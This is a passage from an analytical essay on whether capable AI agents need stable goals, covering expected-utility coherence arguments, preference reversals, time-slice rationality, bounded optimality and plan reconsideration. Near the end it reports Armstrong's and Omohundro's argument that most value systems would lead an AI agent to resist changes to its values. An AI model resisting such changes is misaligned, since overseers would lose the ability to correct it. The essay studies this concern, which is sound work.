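A commenter asked Soares for falsifiable predictions and meanwhile offered some of their own, mainly that AIs could do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without having general goals that carry across situations. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025, AIs would write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with random novels from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be human readers who didn't know which book was which, or language models that agreed with human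 readers at least 70% of the time on similar tasks.

If that happened, the commenter was 85% confident that AIs could do it while remaining basically as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Soares wrote. The deadline has passed, and anyone could settle the first part by running the comparison. The second part is harder to check because the commenter admitted to not having defined "tool-like". Another reply argued that the disagreement was nearly all about how to define the term, and that defining it would take real scientific progress. The commenter would have accepted an informally judged bet, or a survey asking AI researchers how strongly a system seemed to want things.

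The same commenter expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolding, a harness that makes the model plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the result in a loop. Researchers can test this by changing the model while keeping the harness fixed, then changing the harness while keeping the model fixed, and checking whether each change lets the system complete longer tasks. Chen and colleagues report that a better harness lets the same model complete longer tasks. This is evidence that harnesses contribute, but it doesn't rule out gains from better models.

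Christiano challenged Soares to name a task that AI systems couldn't do until they wanted things. He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had sped up research and development tenfold. A commenter responded with a test that Soares had proposed in another context. Developers would train a model only on text written by the end of 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do, to see whether it would recognise how hard it is to specify good values directly and propose indirect methods, as later researchers did. The test wouldn't work on ordinary models because their training data includes those researchers' work. It also seems to test original thought more than wanting, though the commenter considered tests of this kind a fairly good measure of a model's ability to plan.

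Ruthenis's forecast is easier to compare with events. In 2025, he expected language models to keep improving, but with steeply diminishing returns, and thought they were approaching a plateau short of artificial general intelligence. The length of tasks that models can complete has kept growing, which counts against a general plateau. This growth is weaker evidence against his diagnosis. Researchers usually measure task length by how long a skilled person would take, and both the watchman's year and the baker's afternoon would get the wrong score on that scale. A better test would hold working time constant and vary how many of its own earlier findings the agent has to build on. If models did equally well regardless of that number, Ruthenis would be wrong about what makes long tasks hard. If their success fell sharply as the number grew, an increase in measured task length would be a poor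 guide to how well they stay on track.

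## Whether rationality requires stable preferences over time

Soares argued from what long tasks demand of an agent, but an older argument starts from rationality. An agent with circular preferences can lose money for nothing, as the flour buyer did to the miller, and a very capable agent presumably wouldn't let that happen. Many writers on AI have inferred that a very capable agent would have consistent preferences, and some have inferred from this that it would pursue a goal.

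### Losing money in a circle

Suppose a baker rents a stall at a market that has a north, a middle and a south stall. She prefers north to middle, middle to south, and south to north, and she would pay up to €20 to move to a stall she prefers. She starts in the north stall with €600. The organiser offers to move her to the south stall, then to the middle and then back to the north, charging €15 for each move. She accepts each offer and ends up back in the north stall with €555. If the organiser keeps making offers, she runs out of money after 40 moves.

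Philosophers call this a money pump. This one works because the baker considers each offer on its own. Suppose she knows that there will be exactly three offers, and that each depends on her accepting the one before. She can see that if she reaches the third offer, she will accept it and end up in the north stall, €45 poorer. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between that result and staying in the south stall, having paid €15. She prefers south to north, so she refuses. So she accepts only the first offer and gets the south stall for €15, which she considers a good price.

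Her preferences are still circular, but this sequence of offers no longer exploits her. A stricter kind of money pump must work even on an agent who knows every trade in advance. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of such arguments in 2022, with one for each axiom of expected utility theory.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

Those axioms come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

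- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

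An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

An agent's utilities come from her own choices. Suppose a bakery manager's worst outcome is closing and her best is opening a second shop, and we give these utilities of 0 and 1. If she finds breaking even for certain exactly as good as a 70% chance of a second shop and a 30% chance of closing, breaking even has a utility of 0.7. A bank offers her a loan that would lead to a second shop with 40% probability, breaking even with 50% and closing with 10%. Its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, so she must prefer the loan to breaking even for certain. Independence justifies this calculation by letting us replace "breaking even" within the loan with the gamble she finds equally good. The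 loan then amounts to a 75% chance of a second shop.

The theorem is not about trades or losses. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) criticises writers on AI safety for having cited it and several similar theorems for years as proof that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will make choices that leave them worse off for no gain. None of the theorems he examines proves this. The complete class theorem does concern such choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are supposed to supply the missing support, but they are arguments whose premises one can deny.

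### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if a capable agent must maximise expected utility, we may learn nothing from this about how it will behave. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah shows how to construct a utility function that any given policy maximises. Let h be the history so far, and let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that acts differently scores less. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

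Under the same recipe, the baker at the market need not be irrational either, because the baker may have wanted exactly that sequence of moves. Katja Grace (2021) gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An airline hasn't money-pumped a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because she wanted the visit.

Similarly, in economics, Zambrano (2005) showed that any sequence of actions could come from an agent who maximises utility over time, if the observer sees only the actions and knows nothing about the agent's payoffs or beliefs. The hypothesis that an agent maximises utility predicts more when the observer knows more about the problem the agent faces.

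One way to give the hypothesis some content is to restrict what the agent can care about. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assumes that only the state of the world at some final time has value. Choices can then conflict. If the storeroom robot can reach both the shelf and the oven from either of two squares, but finishes at the shelf from one square and at the oven from the other, it can't strictly prefer one of them. But this assumption supplies much of what the argument was meant to establish, since an agent that cares only about the final state has something to steer towards from its first step. Other defenders appeal to the limits of computation, which rule out most of the utility functions that Shah's recipe produces.

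### Avoiding loss without complete preferences

Thornley disputes a different step. He argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences, and therefore not maximise expected utility, without being vulnerable to a money pump.

Suppose a baker has to choose between a hotel job in Lyon and a job in her parents' village, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra euro a month at the hotel would be enough to make her choose Lyon. If she still has no preference with the extra euro, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. People often have such gaps. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that under orthodox decision theory, these people are irrational and have no guidance on how to choose.

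A gap in her preferences seems to make her easy to exploit. She has an offer from Lyon at €3,000 a month. Someone invites her to exchange it for the village job, and then to exchange the village job for the Lyon job at €2,900. She has no preference between the two jobs in either exchange, so she may agree to both and lose €100 a month.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Once the baker has given up Lyon at €3,000, she won't take it at €2,900, so she keeps the village job. Keeping it leaves her no worse off by her own standards, because she didn't prefer Lyon at €2,900 to the village.

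He also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the baker has given up X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z. The policy requires her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, and she would have kept X because she could foresee that giving it up could lead only to something worse.

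The older argument may be even weaker, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Still, Thornley's policy doesn't help the baker at the market, whose strict preferences are not transitive.

The policy requires memory. When the baker chooses between the village and Lyon at €2,900, the two offers look the same whether or not she has already turned down a better one from Lyon. She avoids the loss only because she remembers turning it down, much as the relief baker in an earlier example had to remember the sign at the front door.

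### Incoherence as a source of pressure

Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but thinks it is more useful to ask which behaviour coherence makes likely. She also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. An observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits a twitching creature's behaviour, but if the creature's preferences actually conflict, it has a reason to resolve the conflict.

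Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user is now paying $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. If the program's goal is for its user to have a good membership and keep her money, it is failing by its own standards, though someone could claim that its goal was exactly this sequence of purchases.

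Grace says such a failure might lead the agent to reform itself, its designers or training to correct it, or more coherent competitors to beat it. She expects the result to be a tidier version of the original agent. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop a taste for a particular sequence of trades. Tidier agents waste less, so she expects them to push harder towards whatever they were already pursuing.

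She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not stopped people from making inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles that tests the independence axiom. The argument also may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah says that a superintelligent AI would quite probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. Both therefore treat the outcome as dependent on how people build and select AI systems. Grace adds that an agent with weak and conflicting goals could become more goal-directed without anyone intending it. This is plausible where the conflict causes losses that the agent or its owner notices, and much less plausible where it causes none.

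### How much of this concerns persistence

The baker at the market has exactly the same preferences all year, but they are circular.

A second stallholder might have preferences that satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms every month, but a ranking that changes between months. He prefers the north stall in January, the south stall in February, the north again in March, and so on. If he pays €15 each time he moves, he has spent €165 by the end of December. The axioms allow this because they apply to one set of preferences and don't require next month's to match. Each payment also gets him the stall he wants at the time. Whether he has made a mistake depends on whether rationality requires anything of him from one month to the next, which the theorem doesn't cover.

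Grace's point about waste comes closer to showing that rationality requires stable preferences. In one of her examples, a company keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different views, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next. Much of the effort is wasted even if each executive has flawless preferences. This is a good reason not to reverse direction during a project, but a weaker reason to keep one objective for good, because a company that finishes one project before starting an unrelated one wastes much less.

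### Preferences that reverse as a date approaches

The second stallholder's tastes change for no reason. A more troubling kind of change is one that people can foresee. Suppose a baker values an amount of money A, received after D days, at A/(1 + D). She can have €100 in 30 days or €110 in 31 days.

| Day | Delay until the €100 | Value of the €100 | Value of the €110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 |
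| 21 | 9 days | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 25 | 5 days | 16.67 | 15.71 |
| 30 | None | 100.00 | 55.00 |

At the start she prefers to wait for the larger sum. From day 22 she prefers the smaller one, and on day 30 she thinks it is worth nearly twice as much. She has learned nothing, and neither payment has changed.

A dealer can profit from this. Suppose she holds a claim to the €100. On day 0, he offers to exchange it for a claim to the €110 if she pays him 10 cents. She accepts, because the exchange is worth about 21 cents to her. On day 30, he offers €60 in cash for the new claim, which she now values at €55, and she accepts again. She ends up with €59.90 on day 30, when she could have had €100. She is worse off by both her day 0 and her day 30 preferences, although they formed a consistent ranking on each day.

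The economist Robert Strotz explained in the 1950s why exponential discounting prevents such reversals. With a discount factor γ for each day, like the one the storeroom robot uses for each move, the €100 is worth 100γ^D and the €110 is worth 110γ^(D+1). The ratio of the second value to the first is always 1.1γ, however far away the payments are. The baker therefore prefers the €110 throughout if γ is above about 0.91, and the €100 throughout if γ is lower.

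Exponential discounting is the only kind of rule based solely on delay that prevents preference reversals, because an extra day always cuts a payment's value by the same percentage. Under the baker's rule, an extra day cuts the value in half when the alternative is immediate, but by only about 3% when the alternative is 30 days away. Whenever the cut varies like this, there are two sums whose order will reverse. €100 and €110 are such a pair, because €100 is about 9% less than €110, and 9% lies between 3% and 50%.

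An agent can be consistent in this way and still be impatient. One with a daily discount factor of 0.5 never reverses its preferences, but it will hardly ever work for anything a month away.

### Three ways to deal with a reversal

An agent that knows it discounts like the baker has three well-known ways to respond. Suppose the dealer also offers, for another 5 cents, a version of the €110 claim that she can't resell.

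| Approach | Day 0 | Day 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foresight | Exchanges the claims for 10 cents | Sells the new claim for €60 | €60 on day 30, less 10 cents |
| Precommitment | Exchanges them and pays 5 cents more for the claim she can't resell | Has no choice to make | €110 on day 31, less 15 cents |
| Sophisticated choice, if every claim can be resold | Refuses, because she predicts that she would sell | Collects her money | €100 on day 30 |
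| Resolute choice | Exchanges the claims for 10 cents | Refuses to sell, because she planned to wait | €110 on day 31, less 10 cents |

Precommitment means removing a later choice. In the classic example, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Precommitment works only if the agent has a suitable way to remove the choice and uses it in time. The baker would have to do so before day 22, because from that day the baker no longer wants to.

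In sophisticated choice, an agent predicts what it will do later and considers only the plans it will follow. This protects the baker from the dealer, but she has to give up the plan she likes best. A sophisticated agent may therefore never start long projects, because it correctly expects to abandon them.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice on practical grounds in 1990. A resolute agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because it adopted the plan, even when it would choose differently starting afresh. For example, the resolute baker gets the same €110 as the baker who paid for a claim she couldn't resell, and saves 5 cents.

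One objection is that on day 30 the baker prefers €60 now to €110 tomorrow, and it is unclear why her decision a month ago should matter to her. The 5 cents she saved give her no reason to stick to the plan, because she keeps them whatever she does. McClennen's argument shows that it is useful to be someone who sticks to plans, but it doesn't quite show that she has a reason to stick to this one on the day.

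Resolute choice is close to what Carlsmith calls execution coherence and is the strongest link so far between rationality and task persistence. But it doesn't lead to a fixed final objective. The baker has to carry out the plan she made on day 0, and on day 32 she can make a completely different one.

### Whether rationality makes demands across time

Some philosophers deny that the baker owes anything to her earlier self. Brian Hedden defends this position, which he calls time-slice rationality, in *Reasons without Persons*. Lenman's critical review, *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the position's two central principles. Synchronicity is the claim that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time. Impartiality is the claim that when you work out what to think or do now, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should count in the same way as your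 beliefs about other people's attitudes.

By these principles, the baker on day 0 and the baker on day 30 in the dealer's trick are like two sisters who share a purse. One buys a claim she thinks is a bargain, and the other sells it for a price she thinks is good. Together they lose €40.10, but neither has been irrational. Two rivals who ruin each other in a price war may likewise each have acted sensibly.

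The position has some appeal, since it seems harsh to call a baker irrational for not following yesterday's plan if she wakes up with no memory of it. Hedden also argues that his approach loses nothing of value. In *Time-slice rationality* (2015), he replaces the usual rule for changing one's beliefs as evidence comes in with a rule about what to believe given the evidence one has now. He also replaces the rule that people should defer to their own future opinions with a rule that they should defer to anyone they take to be an expert. Under this rule, a person should defer to her future self if she expects to know more by then, but not if she expects to be drunk.

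On this view, it is still often rational to persist with a project. A manager halfway through refitting a bakery usually has good current reasons to finish, such as the money she would lose by stopping and the value of a working shop.

One line of objection starts from the fact that reasoning takes time. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that since there are rules for reasoning well, there are rules about how to change one's attitudes over time. Abelard Podgorski argues similarly about mental processes in general. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, replies that Podgorski's examples are unconvincing. He allows that there might be requirements on processes such as reasoning, but only as consequences of deeper requirements that apply at single times.

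Other objections concern plans. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one rule of rationality applies across time, namely that people should fill in the details of their partial plans, which the philosopher Michael Bratman considers central to intention. But a time-slice theorist can try to restate this as a rule about the plans a person has now, an option the article also explores.

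The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* uses the example of a student who wants a bachelor's degree and has to choose a subject and stay with it for years, which seems to require a stable commitment. Hedden can answer that each year she has current reasons to continue. This answer works less well for a student who switches every September to a subject she finds slightly more interesting. Each switch may be reasonable given what she knows and wants at the time, yet after ten years she still doesn't have the degree she wanted all along.

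### Failing through reasonable steps

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a purer case of this in 1990. A man agrees to wear a device that gives him a constant electric current. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he starts at 0. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't tell neighbouring settings apart, so each week taking the money seems clearly worthwhile. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would happily give it all back to return to 0.

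His preferences form a circle like those of the baker at the market, but with 1,001 options instead of three. Nothing tempts him merely because it is close, and his preferences don't change along the way. Quinn thought these preferences were reasonable, and that the man should use a form of resolute choice, picking a sensible stopping point in advance and keeping to it even though one more step would improve his position when he gets there.

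Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offered another reading in 2012, in which the man has a project, living without serious pain, whose boundaries are vague, so no single setting makes the difference between success and failure. Many ordinary projects are also vague in this way. Suppose a baker wants to write a cookbook and has 300 free afternoons, on any of which she could earn €80 in the shop instead. Losing one afternoon will not stop her from finishing the book. But if she works in the shop every afternoon for that reason, she ends up with €24,000 and no book, even though she may have wanted the book far more than the money.

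Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that she may take the €80 on any particular afternoon, but not on nearly all of them. She can therefore act irrationally over the whole period without acting irrationally on any one afternoon. She doesn't need to find a perfect stopping point, as long as she writes enough before it is too late. If they are right, Hedden's Synchronicity is false, because at least one requirement of rationality applies to a stretch of time and not to any moment within it. I think this threatens his view more seriously than the objections about reasoning do, because there is no obvious way to derive the requirement from rules for single afternoons.

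A critic can object that if pain and money can be put on the same scale, and going from 0 to 1,000 makes the man worse off overall, then the changes in his welfare over the 1,000 steps must add up to a negative number. At least one step must therefore make him worse off, and taking it is a mistake even if he can't feel the difference. To resist this, defenders of Tenenbaum and Raffman's view have to deny either that such a scale exists or that a difference he can't feel can matter to him. Thornley's preferential gaps make the first denial defensible, because a person with incomplete preferences has no single scale of that kind.

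Either way, the case shows a risk in long tasks that the earlier arguments did not cover. An agent can remember its goal, want it as much as ever and meet no obstacles, and still fail by taking many small diversions that each look harmless. A bakery manager who reviews her spending one invoice at a time may run out of money in the same way.

### When an agent has reason to prevent a change

None of these arguments implies that changing objectives is irrational in itself. If the bakery's owner decides to sell it and train as a nurse, her preferences can satisfy every axiom before and after the decision. On Hedden's view she has broken no rule of rationality. Even Tenenbaum and Raffman can criticise her only if she still cares about the bakery and has let it fail through a series of small choices. McClennen's argument gives her some reason to finish a plan she would otherwise drop, but not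 to want the same thing for ever.

But suppose that in January she can already foresee the decision to sell, and she wants the bakery to be open in December. The sale would be a loss by her January preferences, so she has the same kind of reason to prevent it that the baker had for buying a claim she couldn't resell. She might sign a lease with a large penalty for leaving early.

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) cites work by Steve Omohundro and writes that most value systems would lead an AI agent to resist changes to its values, because keeping them helps it achieve what it currently values. He thinks the problem is worse for an agent that has to learn its values while it is operating, since its current values will influence how it learns. For example, a baker who loves rye and has to find out what her customers like might hand out only rye samples.

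The strength of this reason depends on what the agent values. An owner who wants the bakery open in December only if she still wants to run it has no reason to commit herself now to keeping it open. Shah suggests that developers could aim for something similar, an AI that takes instructions in ordinary language and doesn't stop people from giving it a new goal, because it understands that they wouldn't want it to stop them. Timing also matters, since a manager who cares only that the bakery is solvent on 31 December has no reason to worry about what she will want in January.

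## What limited time and computation change

In most of the arguments about rationality, thinking takes no time or computation. The baker at the market ranks her stalls instantly, and the sophisticated chooser predicts her own behaviour a month ahead without effort. Real agents take time to think, and flour prices can change while they do.

The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that *satisfice*. Such an agent takes the first option it finds that meets a preset standard, called its aspiration level. Suppose a bakery manager is phoning suppliers to buy a year's flour. Their quotes are spread evenly between €1,000 and €2,000, and each call takes €20 worth of her time. If she phones 100 suppliers, her best quote will probably be about €1,010, but the calls will cost her €2,000. If she accepts the first quote of €1,200 or less, she needs five calls on average and pays about €1,100 for the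 flour, so her total cost is about €1,200. No other aspiration level gives a lower average total, because once she has a quote of €1,200, one more call would save her €20 on average and cost her €20.

### From the best action to the best program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian agree that Simon's work helps describe real agents, but object that it gives no general account of how to design one. An aspiration level of €1,200 may be ideal for someone who phones suppliers one at a time, but the manager might do better with a different method, such as asking another baker.

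They also reject the older standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which no real agent can do in a complicated environment because the calculation takes time. Under a weaker standard, the agent only has to eventually find the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard by searching every possible continuation, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A third standard requires the agent to do the best amount of thinking for each decision, but working out how long to think also takes thought, and can be harder than the original decision.

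Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E).

M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility when M runs a given program in an environment from E. Slow thinking lowers V automatically, because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. At least one program must have the highest V, because a machine with limited memory can run only a finite number of different programs. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits, so knowing that a best chess program exists does little to help anyone find it.

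The utility function in this definition belongs to the designer. Russell and Subramanian note that a program may represent it explicitly but doesn't have to. The best bakery program for a small machine might be a list of rules about when to order flour that never ranks outcomes. An agent can therefore be boundedly optimal without having consistent preferences or a final objective of its own.

One of their examples shows how the best program depends on time pressure. An agent has three decision rules. The quick one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. When time runs out, the agent acts on the best rule it has finished. If it hasn't finished any, it scores nothing.

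| Program | Score if time runs out at 8 seconds | Average score if time runs out at random between 0 and 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rule only | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Medium rule only | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Quick rule, then medium rule | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The slow rule is best when the agent knows it has 8 seconds, but it does worse than the others when the deadline is unpredictable. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads addresses on letters and must finish each letter before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of rules performed about 7% better than the best single rule on the same hardware.

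Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is stable. Suppose two bakeries agree to keep their prices up for 100 days, although either would gain on any given day by undercutting the other. On the last day neither has anything to lose by cheating, so both will cheat. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back on day 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman showing that, in games of this kind, two players can settle into an essentially cooperative pattern if both are simple enough machines relative to the number of rounds.

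### A program that only needs a faster machine

Finding the very best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is some constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment,

V*(l, kM) ≥ V*(l′, M) for every other program l′.

V* is a program's worst result among environments of a given complexity, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. The program needs only a faster machine to match any rival program. Computer scientists judge sorting methods similarly, since they care whether a method becomes hopelessly slow on long lists, but not whether it takes twice as long as it could.

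This looser standard allows one program to handle many kinds of time pressure. The program runs the best method for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If it has to stop after t seconds, the first time limit of at least t is less than 2t, and all the limits up to and including that one add up to less than 4t. A machine four times faster can therefore finish the method for that limit in time, so the designer doesn't need to know the deadline in advance. However, if delay steadily reduces the value of the result and nothing signals when to act, the program needs an aspiration level to determine when it stops.

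### The cost of looking ahead

An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 10²⁰ action sequences over 20 steps. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could check all sequences only three steps longer in the same time.

If the agent already knows three good waypoints, it can divide the 20 steps into four legs of five steps. Each leg has 10⁵ possible sequences, so it has to check only 4 × 10⁵ in total, which takes the same computer less than a thousandth of a second.

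Counting sequences exaggerates the problem when many of them lead to the same place. The storeroom robot has about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves, but only nine squares to stand on. It can work backwards from the last move, recording the best direction from each square. This finds the best route after considering 720 combinations of square, direction and time. The shortcut is much less useful in a bakery, where the situation includes every debt, order and broken appliance, so it hardly ever repeats exactly.

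Way-points save time only if they are good. A manager who wants a hotel contract might decide that she must first buy a van and then hire a driver. She could find the cheapest way to do both and never discover that the hotel would have collected the bread. Looking for way-points also takes computation. With 100 candidates for each of the three way-points, the agent would have to search five steps ahead from 301 places, or about 30 million sequences. This search is still very quick, but it fails if none of the candidates is good.

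The agent also has to treat each way-point as settled during the leg that leads to it, because it compares only the ways of reaching that way-point and hasn't worked out what any other destination would be worth. An agent that could search all 10²⁰ sequences would never need to do this. If the manager buys the van in March and drops the plan in April, she has paid for a van she doesn't need. If she drops every plan after one leg, she may carry out each leg perfectly and still have no contract at the end of the year.

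### Plans that resist reconsideration

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, make a more general argument for deciding things in advance. Deliberation takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that invalidate the assumptions it started from. A plan reduces deliberation by giving the agent a specific problem to work on, such as how to get to a meeting on time, and by letting it ignore options that would make it miss the meeting.

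A plan can do this only if the agent rarely reconsiders it, so Bratman and colleagues conclude that plans should be reasonably stable. Plans should also be partial, because an agent can't foresee everything. For example, someone may decide to buy a book on the way home and leave open which route to take and which card to pay with. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, describes his view as requiring a special reason to give up an adopted plan.

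Limited time gives an agent a reason to stop reconsidering its plans, but even an agent with unlimited resources can persist with a task. Bratman and colleagues allow that such an agent could perhaps work out the best course of action again at every instant. If its preferences stay the same and nothing important happens, a good plan will keep coming out best each time it checks, so it could reconsider every second for a year and still finish the job.

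Limits can also make reconsideration unreliable. Suppose two bread recipes are almost equally profitable, and a manager can only estimate their profits roughly. If she re-estimates them every Monday, chance will often change which one looks better. If she forgets to count the cost of switching, she will keep paying to retrain her staff. She does better to choose one recipe and not reconsider for a while, unlike an agent that could calculate the profits exactly.

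In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman writes that planning suits our limited resources and also helps to organise our lives over time and with other people. A hotel can more easily rely on a bakery that has committed to 200 rolls a day than on one that works out the best use of its flour every morning. For this reason, even an agent with unlimited time and computation might want to make commitments if the people it deals with can't predict its calculations.

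### When the plan no longer fits

An agent that never reconsiders will keep following plans that no longer make sense. Suppose a bakery's production plan has a 2% chance each day of going out of date, for example because a school cancels its order. An outdated plan wastes €50 a day until the manager reviews it, and each review takes €60 worth of her time.

| How often she reviews the plan | Daily cost of reviews | Daily cost of outdated plans | Total |
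|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | €60.00 | €0.50 | €60.50 |
| Every 12 days | €5.00 | €5.55 | €10.55 |
| Every 30 days | €2.00 | €12.40 | €14.40 |
| Every 100 days | €0.60 | €28.40 | €29.00 |

Reviewing the plan every 12 days is about the best she can do. If plans went out of date four times as often, she should review them about once a week. If a review cost only 60 cents, she should do one every day. An agent that thinks much faster therefore has less reason to put off reviewing its plans, unless its problems also become harder.

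The manager can do better than a fixed timetable if she notices events that call for a review. Bratman and colleagues propose an architecture that normally filters out options incompatible with the current plan, but lets certain problems and opportunities override this filter. If the override is too sensitive, the agent spends its time reconsidering plans that were fine, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that matter. Even a review that rightly changes the plan takes time the agent could have spent on something else.

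Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains why no override that triggers reconsideration can be perfect. It has to take much less computation than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. But if it could always predict the result of deliberation, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate at all. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when some incompatible option is valuable enough in a respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, someone who has booked a trip to a Broadway musical hears that a favourite artist is playing near home. Noticing that the artist is a favourite takes no effort and is enough reason to reconsider the trip, although the person may still decide to go.

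This rule depends heavily on what an agent can easily notice. A bakery manager will reconsider at once if her oven catches fire, but may not notice that her customers are slowly getting older. The philosopher John Pollock offers a broader standard that doesn't require her to notice every change. He argues that there may be no best overall plan, and that real agents couldn't find it if there were, so they should adopt a good plan and improve it as they find better ones. This is close to satisficing, except that the search continues after the agent has started to act.

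### Planning less far ahead than the goal

Limited information can also give an agent a reason to plan over a shorter period than the one it cares about. A bakery manager wants the highest profit by the end of the year and has to choose between two delivery firms. The first charges €100 less to set up, but in a three-week trial the second brought in €5 more a week. The second firm therefore looks €80 worse if she plans four weeks ahead and €160 better if she plans 52 weeks ahead.

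If the extra €5 is real, planning only four weeks ahead costs her €160. If it was luck and the two firms are equally good, planning a year ahead costs her €100, because she has multiplied a chance difference by 52. After only a three-week trial, luck is a serious possibility. A longer trial would give her more reason to trust the year-ahead calculation.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes. Their agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities, having tried each action n times in each state. It plans with one discount factor, γ, although people will judge its policy by a larger one, γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the best policy is at most:

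R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ.

A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 means 10 steps and 0.99 means 100. The formula's first error term equals R_max times the difference between the true horizon and the planning horizon, so it is zero when the agent plans over the full horizon. This term covers the later consequences that the agent ignores, like the €160 if the second firm really is better.

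The second term covers mistakes in the agent's model of the world, like the €100 it loses by trusting a lucky trial. It grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon, and shrinks as the agent collects more data. It also grows with |Π|, the number of candidate policies, because an agent that chooses among more policies is more likely to pick one that only looks good by chance. Jiang and colleagues show that a longer horizon never reduces this number. In a world with ten states and two actions, an agent that considers only immediate rewards has just one candidate policy, if no two actions tie for the highest reward in any state. With a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies become candidates, unless every state offers the same maximum reward.

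The bound is more useful for showing how the best planning horizon grows with data than for estimating the loss. In that ten-state world, with a true horizon of 100 steps, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies counted, the bound is lowest at a planning horizon of about 10 steps when n is 10,000 and about 96 steps when n is a million. But even with a million trials of each action, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 52 times R_max, when the largest possible loss is 100 times R_max. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) calls such bounds loose because they ignore the structure of the environment.

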